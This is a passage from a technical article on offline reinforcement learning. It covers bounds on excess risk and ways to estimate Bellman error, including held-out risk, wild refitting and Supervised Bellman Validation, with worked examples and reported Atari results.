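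The bounds also require that the validation data did not influence the regressors. Zitovsky and colleagues kept the weights from the training pass with the lowest validation error, which favours passes whose error was low by chance. They often started the next candidate's regressor from the weights kept for the previous candidate, so the validation data could also influence later regressors through their starting weights.

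We can correct for such choices by counting every network that might have resulted. On Seaquest, weights were passed from one regressor to the next up to three times before a fresh start. If each regressor trained for 20 epochs, it would have at most $20^4 = 160{,}000$ possible versions. Counting all of them for all 100 candidates raises the allowance from Hoeffding's inequality only from 0.0013 to 0.0020.

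It is harder to count the choices people make after looking at validation results, such as trying a new architecture because the old one did badly. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, warns that calling data a test set does not make it one. If we try a second method because we dislike the first one's test result and then keep the better of the two, its test error is no longer an unbiased estimate. Keeping some data untouched until all choices are final avoids this bias.

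### Held-out risk as a bound on excess risk

The noise floor can't be negative, so the held-out risk plus its allowance is a valid $b$ for BErMin for any network and any backup, however rough.

This $b$ exceeds the excess risk by the noise floor of the candidate's target plus the allowance. By the conditional-variance identity, the squared TD error exceeds the Bellman error by the same noise floor. If the noise floor is 0.001, $b$ is nearly exact, but we could also rank the candidates by squared TD error and be wrong by at most 0.001, without training any regressors. The bound is therefore tight only in nearly deterministic environments, where we could use squared TD error instead. Zitovsky and colleagues expect squared TD error to do better than their own regression method in a deterministic environment because it avoids the regressor's approximation error.

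In a noisy environment, this $b$ fails the same way the certified risk did in the coin game. It also gives BErMin no advantage over squared TD error, because BErMin's total bounds the Bellman error only up to a factor of 2, while squared TD error bounds it from above without that factor.

### Differences between regressors

Held-out data are more informative when we compare two regressors for the same candidate. Both have the same noise floor, as the large and small networks did earlier, so the difference in their risks equals the difference in their excess risks. This difference is also a lower bound on the worse regressor's excess risk, because the better one's excess risk can't be negative.

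Zitovsky and colleagues trained four architectures to predict the backup of the same Q-function on Seaquest. If we ignore sampling error, the architectures' validation errors imply the following limits.

| Architecture | Held-out risk | Excess risk at least | Excess risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 0.097 | 0.032 | 0.097 |
| IMPALA-deep, from earlier work | 0.089 | 0.024 | 0.089 |
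| Moderately deep | 0.079 | 0.014 | 0.079 |
| Deepest | 0.065 | 0 | 0.065 |

The standard network's predictions must therefore differ from the true backup by a root-mean-square error of at least $\sqrt{0.032} \approx 0.18$. We know much less about the deepest network. Its excess risk is 0.005 if the noise floor is 0.060, but 0.065 if the game is deterministic. Knowing the noise floor would determine the excess risk in all four rows.

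Sampling error is less of a problem when estimating the difference between two regressors' risks than when estimating each risk separately, because both regressors are evaluated on the same noisy targets. The difference in squared error is small wherever the two predictions are close, as in the derivation of the a priori bounds. For example, if these differences lie between $-1$ and 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 2.5 million independent transitions determine their mean to within about 0.0004.

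### A candidate as its own regressor

A candidate $Q_m$ can also serve as a predictor of its own target. Its risk is then the squared TD error, and its excess risk is the Bellman error. Comparing it with a trained regressor $\hat f$, whose risk is $R(\hat f)$, gives

$$\text{squared TD error} - R(\hat f) = \mathrm{MSBE}(Q_m) - \text{excess risk of } \hat f.$$

Jiang and Xie describe a method from 2008 that estimates the Bellman error by this difference. On held-out data, the estimate is too low on average by the regressor's excess risk. Together with the upper bound above, this places the Bellman error between the squared TD error minus $R(\hat f)$ and the squared TD error. In the coin game with perfect regressors, these limits are 0 and 10.125 for the true Q-function, and 4.5 and 6.12 for the rival. The intervals overlap, so we can't use them to prove that the true Q-function is better.

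Zitovsky and colleagues recommend checking whether the regressor's held-out risk is larger than the candidate's squared TD error. If it is, the same equation implies that the regressor's excess risk is larger than the Bellman error we want to measure. The candidate then predicts its own backup better than the regressor does, and we should look for a better architecture or better training settings.

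### Why the noise does not cancel between candidates

Two candidates have different targets and therefore different noise floors. The difference in risk between their regressors is the difference in excess risk plus the difference in noise floor. In the coin game, perfect regressors have risks of 10.125 for the true Q-function and 1.62 for the rival. Even if the rival's regressor were off by 2 everywhere, its risk would be 5.62, still well below that of the perfect regressor for the true Q-function.

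We can still compare two architectures over many candidates if both must predict every target, because the total noise is then the same for both and cancels. Zitovsky and colleagues chose one training configuration for most of their Atari regressors this way, by minimizing validation error across backups and datasets. This shows which configuration has the lowest average excess risk, but not which candidates it works well for.

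### Choosing a regressor by cross-validation

Suppose we have several regressors for one target and select the one with the lowest held-out risk. If every held-out risk is within $\epsilon$ of the true risk, the selected regressor's risk is at most $2\epsilon$ above the lowest among them. The same bound holds for excess risk, because the noise cancels when we compare two regressors. With 100 regressors and 2.5 million transitions, $2\epsilon$ is 0.0026 for losses between 0 and 1. This guarantees that the selected regressor is nearly as good as the best of the 100, but the best may still be poor.

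*Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* gives finite-sample results for choosing between whole classes of models before training the final one. The probability of a correct choice depends on the gap between the lowest risk overall and the lowest risk reachable in any class that doesn't contain a best predictor. We can apply the same idea to the four trained networks from Seaquest. The risks of the best two differ by 0.014, so we need every held-out risk to be accurate to within 0.007. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 52,000 independent transitions are enough if losses are at most 1, but we need 10,000 times as many if squared errors can reach 100. We don't know the gap in advance, however.

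The paper's bounds must hold for every function in a class, so they depend on the class's VC dimension, a measure of complexity closely related to the pseudo-dimension. For deep networks, this dependence makes the bounds large, like the a priori bounds. The paper acknowledges that such pessimistic bounds may not be useful in practice.

In $k$-fold cross-validation, we divide the data into $k$ parts and train $k$ networks, each on all parts but one. We test each network on the part left out of its training. The average of the $k$ test errors estimates the average risk of these networks, not the risk of a final network trained on all the data. For squared error, we can average the predictions of the $k$ networks instead of training a final network, because the risk of the averaged prediction is at most the average of their risks. If we split the 12.5 million transitions of an Atari training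 and validation set into five folds and compared 100 candidates, we would test 500 networks on 2.5 million transitions each. We would still get a bound on the risk, with a Hoeffding allowance of 0.0014, nearly the same as before, and every transition would contribute to training.

### Estimating the noise floor

To obtain the excess risk, we would have to subtract the noise floor from the risk. Statisticians have studied how to estimate the noise floor, for example Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003). For BErMin, however, an estimate that is too high is dangerous because it makes $b$ too small. An upper bound on the excess risk requires a lower bound on the noise floor, and the usual methods tend to overestimate it. Training a better regressor, for instance, only gives a tighter upper bound, since every regressor's risk is at least as large as the noise floor.

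Repeated draws avoid this problem. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent targets from the same state and action, the expected value of $(Y-Y')^2/2$ is the conditional variance. But drawing two next states on purpose requires a simulator, and a simulator would make $b$ unnecessary.

A log may contain a few repeated pairs by chance, such as those from the opening screen of a game. These give a valid but weak lower bound on the noise floor, because the variance everywhere else is at least 0. If repeated pairs make up 3% of the data and have an average variance of 0.2, the noise floor is at least $0.03 \times 0.2 = 0.006$, ignoring sampling error.

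Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the noise variance from pairs of similar states instead of identical ones. For two states with independent noise, the average of $(Y_i-Y_j)^2/2$ is the mean of their two variances plus half the squared difference between their backups, so the estimate is too high on average when the backups differ. For example, if the noise variance is 0.01 and the backups are 0.3 and 0.7, the estimate averages 0.09. A regressor with a risk of 0.10 would then seem to have an excess risk of 0.01 instead of 0.09.

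In *A nearest neighbor estimate of the residual variance*, Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2018) bound the estimate's variance by a quantity that does not depend on the number of input variables. The main difficulty in high dimensions is therefore bias, which arises because even the nearest neighbour is far away.

*Optimal estimation of variance in nonparametric regression with random design* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2019) derives the best possible rate for estimating a constant noise variance. The estimator averages half the squared difference between outputs over all pairs of inputs within distance $h$ of each other. In $d$ dimensions, about $n^2h^d$ pairs are this close. A smaller $h$ reduces the bias, which is of order $h^{2\alpha}$ for a function of smoothness $\alpha \le 1$, but leaves fewer pairs to average. With the best $h$, the typical error is of order $n^{-4\alpha/(4\alpha+d)}$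 or $n^{-1/2}$, whichever is larger. The next table sets $\alpha$ and all constants to 1, as in the earlier calculation for Atari.

| Dimension | Typical error in the noise floor at $n = 10^7$ | Transitions needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 28,224 (all pixels) | 0.998 | $10^{14{,}114}$ |
| 175 | 0.70 | $3 \times 10^{89}$ |
| 20 | 0.07 | $10^{12}$ |
| 4 | 0.0003 | $10^4$ |

Estimating the noise floor is easier than estimating the backup because it requires only one average over the whole log, not an accurate prediction at every input. Estimating the backup to the same accuracy in 20 dimensions needed $10^{22}$ transitions. The method could work well with four variables, but in 20 dimensions its error of 0.07 is larger than the deepest Seaquest network's held-out risk. The result also assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but in the coin game the variance is 20.25 in one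 state and 0 in the others.

The toy problem in Zitovsky and colleagues' paper had only four variables, but they still simulated 2,000 new trajectories of 100 steps to approximate the true backups. They averaged the targets of the 100 nearest neighbours from these trajectories rather than from the log, which had only 625 transitions. They doubled the weight of the one variable that mattered for the reward, but a real user would not know which variable to favour.

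Without assumptions about the backup or the noise, no method can improve on the held-out risk when states never repeat. Consider two worlds:

- In World A, every transition has a target of 0 or 1, decided by a fresh coin flip. The backup is 0.5 everywhere.
- In World B, a coin flip decided the target of each state and action once and for all. The transitions are deterministic, and the backup is 0 or 1.

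If no state appears twice, the logs of the two worlds look the same. A regressor that always predicts 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 in both, but its excess risk is 0 in World A and 0.25 in World B. A bound that is valid in World B must be at least 0.25 with high probability, so it must also be that large in World A.

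## Bounding excess risk by refitting on randomized residuals

The two coin-flip worlds show that we must assume something about the backup or the noise to get a useful bound on excess risk. *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (Wainwright, 2025) assumes that positive and negative noise are equally likely and that the fitting method reacts stably to changes in its targets. Under these assumptions, wild refitting needs no held-out data or knowledge of the regressor's architecture, only the ability to rerun the same training procedure on new targets.

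This method tests how closely the training procedure follows noise. We can't observe the real noise in the targets, but we can add artificial noise of about the same size, retrain, and measure how far the predictions move.

### Excess risk and optimism

Let $f_0$ be the backup, $\hat f$ the regressor and $w_i = Y_i - f_0(x_i)$ the noise in the $i$-th target. Wainwright treats the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as fixed, so the excess risk is the average of $(\hat f(x_i) - f_0(x_i))^2$ over the logged inputs. Expanding $(Y_i - \hat f(x_i))^2$ gives

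$$\text{excess risk} = \Big[\text{training error} - \frac1n\sum_i w_i^2\Big] + 2\cdot\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i w_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\big)}_{\text{optimism}}.$$

The optimism is large when the regressor's errors point in the same direction as the noise, which happens when the regressor has fitted some of the noise. As with the certificates, if the regressor fits the training targets at least as well as the backup does, the bracket is at most zero, so the excess risk is at most twice the optimism.

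Wild refitting estimates the optimism as follows.

1. Train $\hat f$ on the original targets.
2. Compute the residuals $\tilde w_i = Y_i - \tilde f(x_i)$, where the pilot $\tilde f$ is either $\hat f$ itself or another regressor.
3. Give each residual a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
4. Choose a noise scale $\rho$ and form the new targets $\hat f(x_i) + \rho\,\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i$.
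5. Train on the new targets to get the refit $f_\rho$.
6. Compute the wild optimism, the average of $\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i\,(f_\rho(x_i) - \hat f(x_i))$.

Flipping a residual's sign doesn't change its size, so inputs with noisy targets also get noisy artificial targets. The name comes from the wild bootstrap, an older method that randomizes residuals in the same way to approximate the distribution of an estimate.

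### An example with four transitions

Suppose the log of the coin game contains four visits to S. For the true Q-function, the backup at S is 4.5 and each target is 9 or 0. The regressor predicts 6.75, the average of the four targets, and also serves as the pilot.

| Visit | Target | Noise | Residual | Random sign | New target with $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | + | 9 |
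| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | − | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | + | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | −4.5 | −6.75 | + | 0 |

The regressor is off by 2.25, so its excess risk is $2.25^2 = 5.06$. The noise also averages 2.25, so the optimism is $2.25 \times 2.25 = 5.06$. The training error is 15.19 and the average squared noise is 20.25, so the identity holds: $15.19 - 20.25 + 2 \times 5.06 = 5.06$.

The new targets average 5.625, so the refit moves by 1.125 and the wild optimism is $1.125^2 = 1.27$. This is only a quarter of the true optimism, mostly because of the signs we drew. The average over all 16 sign patterns is 3.80, which is still too low because the regressor fitted part of the noise, leaving residuals smaller than the noise. A noise scale of 4/3 corrects for this and raises the average to 5.06. A $\rho$ slightly above 1 can therefore give a good estimate, but an upper bound that holds with high probability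 requires more than this adjustment.

### The two theorems

The first theorem turns the wild optimism into a bound. Let $f^\dagger$ be the function that the procedure would fit to noise-free targets, and let $r$ be at least the root-mean-square distance between $\hat f$ and $f^\dagger$. Choose $\rho$ so that the refit moves by exactly $2r$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 4e^{-t^2}$,

$$\text{optimism} \le \text{wild optimism} + \big(3r + \|f^\dagger - f_0\|\big)\frac{2\,\|w\|_\infty\,t}{\sqrt n} + \text{pilot error},$$

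where $\|w\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute noise value in the log. The refit has to move by $2r$ because every function within $r$ of $f^\dagger$ is within $2r$ of $\hat f$. Among all functions that close to $\hat f$, the refit is the one that best matches the artificial noise. The pilot error corrects for measuring the residuals from the pilot, when the real noise is measured from the unknown backup.

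We still need $r$, which the second theorem provides if the functions that the procedure can return form a convex set. Apart from allowances for chance and pilot error, $r$ can be the larger of the distance the refit moves and twice the wild optimism divided by that distance. As $\rho$ grows, the distance increases and the ratio does not, so the bound is tightest at the $\rho$ that makes them equal.

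In the example, the refit moves by $1.125\rho$ and the ratio is always 2.25. The two are equal at $\rho = 2$, which gives $r = 2.25$. The first theorem then requires a move of 4.5, so $\rho = 4$ and the wild optimism is $1.125 \times 4.5 = 5.06$. By luck, both $r$ and the wild optimism are exactly right, and the bound on the excess risk is 10.1, twice its true value. Other draws of the random signs would have given an optimism of 0, 20.25 or 45.6. An optimism of 0 has probability 1/8 and would be badly wrong without the allowances.

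These allowances are large for a simple average. With 100 visits to S, the excess risk is about 0.20, but at 95% confidence the middle term of the first theorem adds 5.1 to the bound on it. More visits don't make this term smaller relative to the excess risk, because both shrink like $1/n$.

The middle term matters less for a complex regressor, whose error shrinks more slowly. Suppose $r = 0.1$, no noise value exceeds 1, the procedure can represent the backup, and we want the failure probability that BErMin requires for each of 100 candidates. The term then adds only 0.0012 for 10 million independent transitions, but 0.15 for 600. The second theorem also has an allowance, which keeps its bound on the squared distance from falling below about $2{,}200/n$ when the noise reaches 1, even if we rescale the targets as favourably as possible. This minimum is 0.0002 for the Atari training set and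 3.6 for the mobile-health log, where the bound is vacuous if all values lie between 0 and 1.

### Neural networks and the assumptions

Twice the optimism is essentially the generalization gap at the logged inputs. Wild refitting therefore bounds how much noise the regressor has fitted, but not how much of the backup it has failed to fit, which is the same difficulty the certificates have.

The regressor that predicted 0 everywhere is an extreme case. It ignores the artificial noise, so refitting does not change its predictions. If we assume that the bracket is at most zero, we get a bound of 0, although the excess risk is 0.04. Early stopping makes this assumption doubtful for real networks too. We could drop the assumption and keep the whole training error in the bound, but the bound would then include the noise floor, as the held-out risk does.

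Early stopping can also make the wild optimism too small. Both theorems require the refit to match the artificial noise as well as any available function can, and a network that stops early may match it less well. The result may still be a fair estimate, since the original network stopped early too, but the theorems no longer guarantee a bound. Starting the refit from the weights of $\hat f$ would be worse, because those weights already reproduce the noise-free part of the new targets. If training stops when held-out error rises, it could then stop almost immediately, leaving the wild optimism near 0.

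The second theorem also requires the fitting procedure to be firmly non-expansive, meaning that if we add $u_i$ to noise-free targets and the predictions move by $v_i$, the average of $v_i^2$ must not exceed the average of $u_iv_i$. Averaging the targets satisfies this with equality. Least squares over any convex set also satisfies the condition, but networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set. Stochastic gradient descent can violate it even when every $u_i$ is 0, because two runs with different random seeds produce different networks. Even with a fixed seed, a small change in the targets may lead to a very different network. Wainwright notes that the condition can hold locally for some non-convex sets, but does not show that it holds for neural networks.

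Memorization is also a problem when the network is its own pilot. If it fits every target exactly, its residuals are 0, so the refit has no artificial noise to fit and the wild optimism is 0. The excess risk at the logged inputs, however, equals the average squared noise. The pilot error accounts for the difference, but we can't compute it because it depends on the backup. Training the pilot on other transitions would avoid the zero residuals.

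### How closely the bounds followed the true error

Wainwright's experiments use simulated noise, so the true error is known. In the first, two smoothing methods, one suited to steps and the other to smooth curves, estimate a function of one variable whose shape is varied from a staircase to a smooth curve. The wild estimates, with $\rho$ between 1.0 and 1.4, rise and fall with the true errors.

The second experiment reconstructs a person's movements in three dimensions from two-dimensional views of 41 markers over 238 frames. The reconstruction method has a parameter that limits the complexity of the movement. With the parameter set to 900, the reconstructed figure spun wildly, and at 200 it shrank. Wild refitting with $\rho = 1.2$ selected a value of about 330, which gave a good reconstruction.

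The image-restoration experiment comes closest to deep learning. A neural network trained on a large image collection penalizes implausible images, and an optimization method balances this penalty against fidelity to the noisy picture. The task is to choose how strongly to smooth.

| Noise added to the image | $\rho$ that gave an upper bound | Result of choosing the smoothing by the bound |
|---|---|---|
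| Gaussian | 1.15 | Same error as the best choice |
| Student-t with 6 degrees of freedom, which has more outliers | 1.30 | Best of the three noise scales tried |
| Much stronger in a central band | 1.30 | Somewhat worse than the best choice, especially with strong noise |

With $\rho = 1.0$ and Student-t noise, the estimated error was far too low and sometimes negative. The right $\rho$ therefore depends on the noise, and Wainwright could recognize it only because the true image was available. The experiment also does not test retraining a network, since the penalty network stays fixed and each refit only reruns the restoration on a new image.

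### Extensions to other losses and random inputs

Haichen Hu and David Simchi-Levi, also at MIT, have published three extensions. One of them, *Perturbing the Derivative* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, September 2025), extends the method to Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error. The conditional mean minimizes the expected value of any Bregman loss, so any of them could be used to estimate a backup. The method creates new targets by adding artificial noise to a derivative of the function that defines the loss, which for squared error is the same as adding it to the predictions. The paper has no experiments, and its theory still requires fixed inputs, symmetric noise and a form of non-expansiveness. The bound also includes the full training error, so it would be at least 0.70 for the large network in the earlier table, whose excess risk is 0.05.

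In November, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2025) published a second paper with the same main title, *Perturbing the Derivative*. They refit twice, once with the artificial noise added and once with it subtracted. This allows asymmetric noise, which is common in Bellman targets. For example, if the target is 1 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise, the noise is either 0.96 or −0.04. Wainwright's theorems can also handle asymmetric noise, but with larger constants. The November paper covers a wider class of convex losses, and its bound on $r$ no longer requires non-expansiveness. But the functions must still form a convex set, and the bound on $r$ requires that set to contain the backup.

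The paper also gives the first rigorous bound on the pilot error, as a multiple of the wild optimism. The result requires distinct inputs and a positive lower bound on the conditional variance of the loss derivative, and the multiple grows as this lower bound shrinks. The result does not apply to the coin game, because the noise is 0 at W and L. The analysis still assumes fixed inputs, and the paper reports no experiments.

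In *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) gave what they describe as the first such bound for random inputs. BErMin needs a bound for random inputs because it compares functions on new transitions. They also reduced the computation each refit takes. In each of $K$ rounds, they draw a random subset of $n^\beta$ observations, with $\beta$ below 1, and refit twice on this subset with opposite artificial noise.

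They tested the method on simulated data with four kinds of regressor.

| Regressor | Target function | Observations | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two hidden layers | Sine curve | 500 to 4,000 | 30 |
| Random forest | Three steps | 1,000 to 20,000 | 20 |
| Five-layer Transformer | Function of five variables with a jump | 2,000 to 8,000 | 10 |
| Seven-layer network | Function of five variables, with heavy-tailed noise | 2,000 to 8,000 | 10 |

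In all four cases, the wild optimism was close to the true excess risk for a well-chosen $\rho$. This is the most relevant evidence so far because the networks were retrained, the Transformer on at most 219 observations at a time. But the authors chose $\rho$ by hand, and the useful range varied between experiments. They list automatic selection of $\rho$ as an open problem.

The plotted values also leave out the theorem's allowances. The allowance for drawing only $K$ subsets is $32\,r\,\tau\sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/K}$, where $\tau$ is the largest possible noise value. With $K = 10$, $r = 0.1$, $\tau = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 2.3, although the excess risk in this case could be as small as 0.01. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about 1.8 million subsets. The theorem then multiplies the whole bound by at least 4.

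Random inputs also require new assumptions. The density of the inputs must lie between two positive constants everywhere in the unit cube, but Atari screens fill almost none of the cube of possible pixel values. The functions' Fourier coefficients must also shrink faster than $|k|^{-d/2}$, where $k$ is the frequency and $d$ is the number of input variables. For general feed-forward networks and Transformers, the paper establishes only a rate of $|k|^{-1}$, which is fast enough only when $d = 1$. It cites a faster rate for ReLU networks.

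Even if these assumptions hold, the required refit distance contains a term that shrinks very slowly. This term is about 30 for four variables, coefficients that shrink like $|k|^{-4}$, $\beta = 0.6$ and 10 million observations, with all constants set to 1. No two functions with values between 0 and 1 are that far apart, so no $\rho$ could make the refit move far enough.

### Using the bound in BErMin

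In the coin game, computing $b$ by wild refitting can succeed where using the held-out risk as $b$ failed. Suppose the log has 100 visits to S and 100 to W or L, and the regressor is a table of averages, which can represent every backup. Without the allowances, the bound averages about 0.8 for the true Q-function and 0.13 for the rival. Adding the held-out scores gives totals of about 0.9 and 4.6, so BErMin selects the true Q-function. The refitting bound still penalizes noisy targets, but unlike the noise floor, this penalty shrinks as the log grows.

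Trajectories usually violate a condition of the theorems for fixed inputs, which require the noise values to be independent and have mean zero given all the inputs. The next state in one transition is usually the input of the following one, so later inputs carry information about earlier noise. In the coin game, if a log lists S and then W, we can tell that the coin favoured W and the noise at S was $+4.5$. This does no harm in a table of averages, which fits each state separately, but a neural network shares its weights between states. The noise in a Bellman regression is a martingale difference sequence, which only has to have mean zero given the past. None of the four papers proves a version of wild refitting under this weaker condition. We could satisfy the stronger condition by keeping one random transition from each independent episode, but this would leave only 24 observations in the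 mobile-health log and 10,000 in the Atari training set.

The fixed-input theory allows noise that varies with the state. The 2026 theorem for random inputs, however, assumes that the noise is independent of the input, so it does not apply to the coin game. A log of transitions has both random inputs and state-dependent noise, and no existing theorem allows both.

The amount of computation depends on how we choose $\rho$. If $\rho$ is given, 100 candidates need 100 original fits and 100 refits. But the theorems require us to search for the $\rho$ that moves the refit by the right distance, and trying five values for each candidate would take 500 refits. Refitting on subsets takes much less computation. With $\beta = 0.6$, a subset of the Atari training set has about 16,000 transitions, so ten rounds of two refits process about 3% as much data as one pass through the full set. But a network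 as large as the standard DQN could memorize the artificial noise in so small a subset. The wild optimism would then be $\rho$ times the average squared residual, which is close to the noise floor and far above the excess risk of a good regressor.

No published work appears to have applied wild refitting to Bellman backups. A first test could use a simulator, such as the one for the mobile-health trial, to draw repeatedly from the same state and action, estimate the true backup, and check whether the bound holds.

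## Estimating the Bellman error by tuned regression

In a noisy environment, none of the bounds so far gives BErMin a $b$ that is valid, computable and small for a deep network. Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV), which Zitovsky and colleagues presented at ICML 2023, does not use $b$. It ranks the candidates by their distance from an estimated backup and relies on ordinary tuning to make that estimate accurate.

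### Supervised Bellman Validation

1. Randomly assign whole trajectories to a training set and a validation set.
2. Train the candidates on the training set.
3. For each candidate $Q_m$, compute the targets and fit several backup regressors to them on the same training set, for example with different architectures or penalties.
4. Keep the regressor $\hat f_m$ with the lowest squared error on the validation set.
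5. Average $(Q_m - \hat f_m)^2$ over the validation set, and choose the candidate with the smallest average.

Tuning partly replaces $b$. In the earlier example of a candidate that equals 0 everywhere, a regressor that also predicts 0 gave it a perfect score. That regressor has a held-out risk of 0.04, while one that predicts the rewards correctly has a risk of 0. Step 4 keeps the one with the lower risk, so the candidate's score is its true Bellman error of 0.04. This works only if the list includes a good regressor, because SBV has nothing like $b$ to penalize the candidate when every regressor is poor.

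Without $b$, SBV also loses BErMin's finite-sample guarantee. Zitovsky and colleagues prove that the score equals the Bellman error with infinite data and a regressor that minimizes the squared error over all functions. They leave finite samples to future work. But SBV can't make the mistake that unequal bounds caused in the three-candidate example, where BErMin selected C although A had the lowest score and Bellman error.

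### Tests on small problems

The toy problem with four state variables shows the effect of noise most directly. Zitovsky and colleagues varied random noise from 0 to 25% of the reward's variance, keeping the total variance constant. They fitted the backups with polynomials, choosing the degree and penalty on only five validation trajectories of 25 steps each. As the noise increased, the policies chosen by squared TD error quickly got worse, while those chosen by SBV stayed about as good.

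In the bicycle task, the program chooses among nine combinations of handlebar torque and body position. The only noise is a small random shift of the rider, and the only non-zero reward is a penalty for falling. Zitovsky and colleagues generated ten logs and used 160 of the 240 episodes in each for training. Most of the candidates were random forests. They scored each method by the average value of the three policies it ranked highest, rescaled to run from 0 to 100%. SBV reached 82% and squared TD error 83%, with standard deviations of about 15 points across logs. Simulating the policies in a learned model of the bicycle reached 72%.

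The mobile-health trial has only two state variables and two actions, treating and not treating, but the outcomes are noisy and each of the ten logs has just 30 short episodes. Squared TD error did much worse here than on the bicycle problem, while importance sampling did much better because rewards arrive at every step. Of these methods, only SBV did well on both problems.

The results of fitted Q-evaluation again depended on its settings. On a mobile-health log, its top three policies scored 0 with one penalty and 98% with another. In three of four tests on the two problems, it also ranked its own training algorithm as the best for producing candidates. SBV has settings too, but they belong to a regression, so we can choose them by held-out error.

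### Atari

The Atari experiments used three logs for each of four games. The table shows the average return of each method's top five networks, where 0% is the worst possible choice of five and 100% the best. Ranges over the three logs are in brackets. Fitted Q-evaluation took so much computation that Zitovsky and colleagues ran it on only one log per game, so the last row gives SBV's results on those same logs.

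| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% (93–98) | 81% (73–90) | 69% (62–74) | 65% (60–71) |
| Squared TD error | 87% (77–98) | 64% (43–77) | 60% (51–67) | 47% (44–52) |
| Importance sampling | 66% (45–90) | 37% (34–39) | 43% (37–55) | 24% (13–34) |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, one log | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |
| SBV, same log | 98% | 69% | 73% | 70% |

SBV had the highest average on every game, but Seaquest was the only game where its worst log was better than the best log of squared TD error. Squared TD error should do better in deterministic games, so SBV's lead suggests that the targets were noisy.

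The comparison with fitted Q-evaluation is less even, because SBV used a deep regressor that Zitovsky and colleagues had tuned on these games (a simpler one for Pong), while fitted Q-evaluation used the standard DQN architecture. Fitted Q-evaluation usually ranked the shallow candidates, which also use that architecture, above the deep ones, although the best networks for Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest were deep. SBV might be biased toward the deep candidates, because their architecture came from the search for a good regressor.

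A second comparison avoids this problem because all its candidates have the same architecture. Zitovsky and colleagues took the best training configuration for each game and used each method to decide when training should have stopped. On all 12 logs, SBV chose a network that was about as good as the final network or better. Squared TD error and importance sampling sometimes chose one that was clearly worse.

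The training and validation sets were uniform subsamples of larger logs. If the sampling picked single transitions rather than whole games, the validation errors could be too low.

### Reusing the training data

BErMin requires separate data for the candidates and the regressors, but SBV trains both on the same set. The Seaquest comparison mentioned earlier supports this choice. For the first ten shallow candidates, regressors trained on a separate set of half the size had a higher validation error. Zitovsky and colleagues found the same for the first ten deep candidates on Breakout.

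However, a more accurate regressor does not always give a more accurate score. In the coin game, suppose a candidate has the correct values at W and L, and its value at S is 6.75, the average of four logged targets (9, 9, 9 and 0). The backup at S is 4.5, so the squared Bellman error there is 5.06. A table of averages fitted to the same four transitions also predicts 6.75, so the candidate's score at S is 0. If the table is fitted to four new transitions instead, the score averages 10.1. The two regressors have the same expected excess risk, so comparing their validation errors would not reveal that the first score is too low and the second too high.

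Reusing data can therefore favour candidates that have fitted the noise in the log. This bias shrinks as the log grows, and SBV's results suggest that it did little harm with 10 million transitions. Splitting the log would also leave less data for training the candidates, an effect that the experiment left out.

### When every candidate has a high Bellman error

On Atari, SBV chose networks much worse than the best available when Zitovsky and colleagues gave it only the shallow candidates, all of which had large Bellman errors. In the Breakout and Seaquest experiment in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, choosing by estimated Bellman error did not reliably beat chance, perhaps because all the candidates there also had large Bellman errors.

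Training many more candidates might produce one with a low Bellman error, but scoring them all would take a lot of computation. Zitovsky and colleagues instead looked for an architecture that predicts backups well and used it for the Q-network. They tried this with the four Seaquest architectures whose held-out risks ran from 0.097 down to 0.065. Used as Q-networks, these earned 7,169, 8,691, 18,337 and 22,573, in order of decreasing risk. A more recent training algorithm with five times as much data earned only 8,795.

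The match makes sense because DQN repeatedly fits a network to the backup of an earlier network, so an architecture that can't represent those backups makes errors in every round. But the evidence is weak because the experiment compared only four architectures on one log. It also used actual play to decide when to stop training each Q-network.

### Cost and diagnostics

SBV took under ten minutes on the smaller problems but almost a week per Atari log on six A100 graphics processors. Choosing among the candidates for one log therefore took about 40 processor-days, compared with about six processor-days to train the 50 deep candidates. Fitted Q-evaluation took around twice as long as SBV. Squared TD error takes almost no time because it needs only one pass over the validation data for each candidate.

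Zitovsky and colleagues needed shortcuts to finish even in a week. They passed weights from one regressor to the next, and they stopped scoring candidates once five new ones in a row had left the top five unchanged. Stopping early relies on the Bellman error becoming very large late in training, as it tended to do here, and it means that some candidates were never scored.

Zitovsky and colleagues recommend two checks for a bad regressor. As described earlier, the regressor's held-out risk should not exceed the candidate's squared TD error. The candidate's score should not exceed it either, because the true Bellman error never does.

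The second check also gives a lower bound on the regressor's excess risk. Suppose the score is 0.09 and the squared TD error is 0.04. The root-mean-square distance from the candidate is then 0.3 to the regressor and at most 0.2 to the backup. By the triangle inequality, the regressor is at least 0.1 from the backup, so its excess risk is at least 0.01, ignoring sampling error.

Passing both checks proves little, because the regressor that predicted 0 everywhere passes them. Its risk is 0.04, equal to the candidate's squared TD error, and it gives a score of 0.

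SBV also doesn't cover actor-critic methods, which are common for continuous actions and train one network to act and another to estimate values. A low Bellman error would show that the value estimates are right for the learned policy, but the policy could still be bad. Zitovsky and colleagues suggest tuning fitted Q-evaluation with SBV and then using it to choose the policy, but combining the two could require too much computation.

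### ModBE: comparing model classes on a shared target

ModBE, from *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoids estimating Bellman errors. It chooses between classes of models, such as networks with 10, 50 or 1,000 hidden units. The classes must be nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. For episodes of $H$ steps, ModBE works as follows.

1. Use 80% of the data for training and the rest for validation.
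2. Train Q-functions with the smallest class, for example by fitted Q-iteration.
3. Compute the targets from these Q-functions, and fit each larger class to the same targets.
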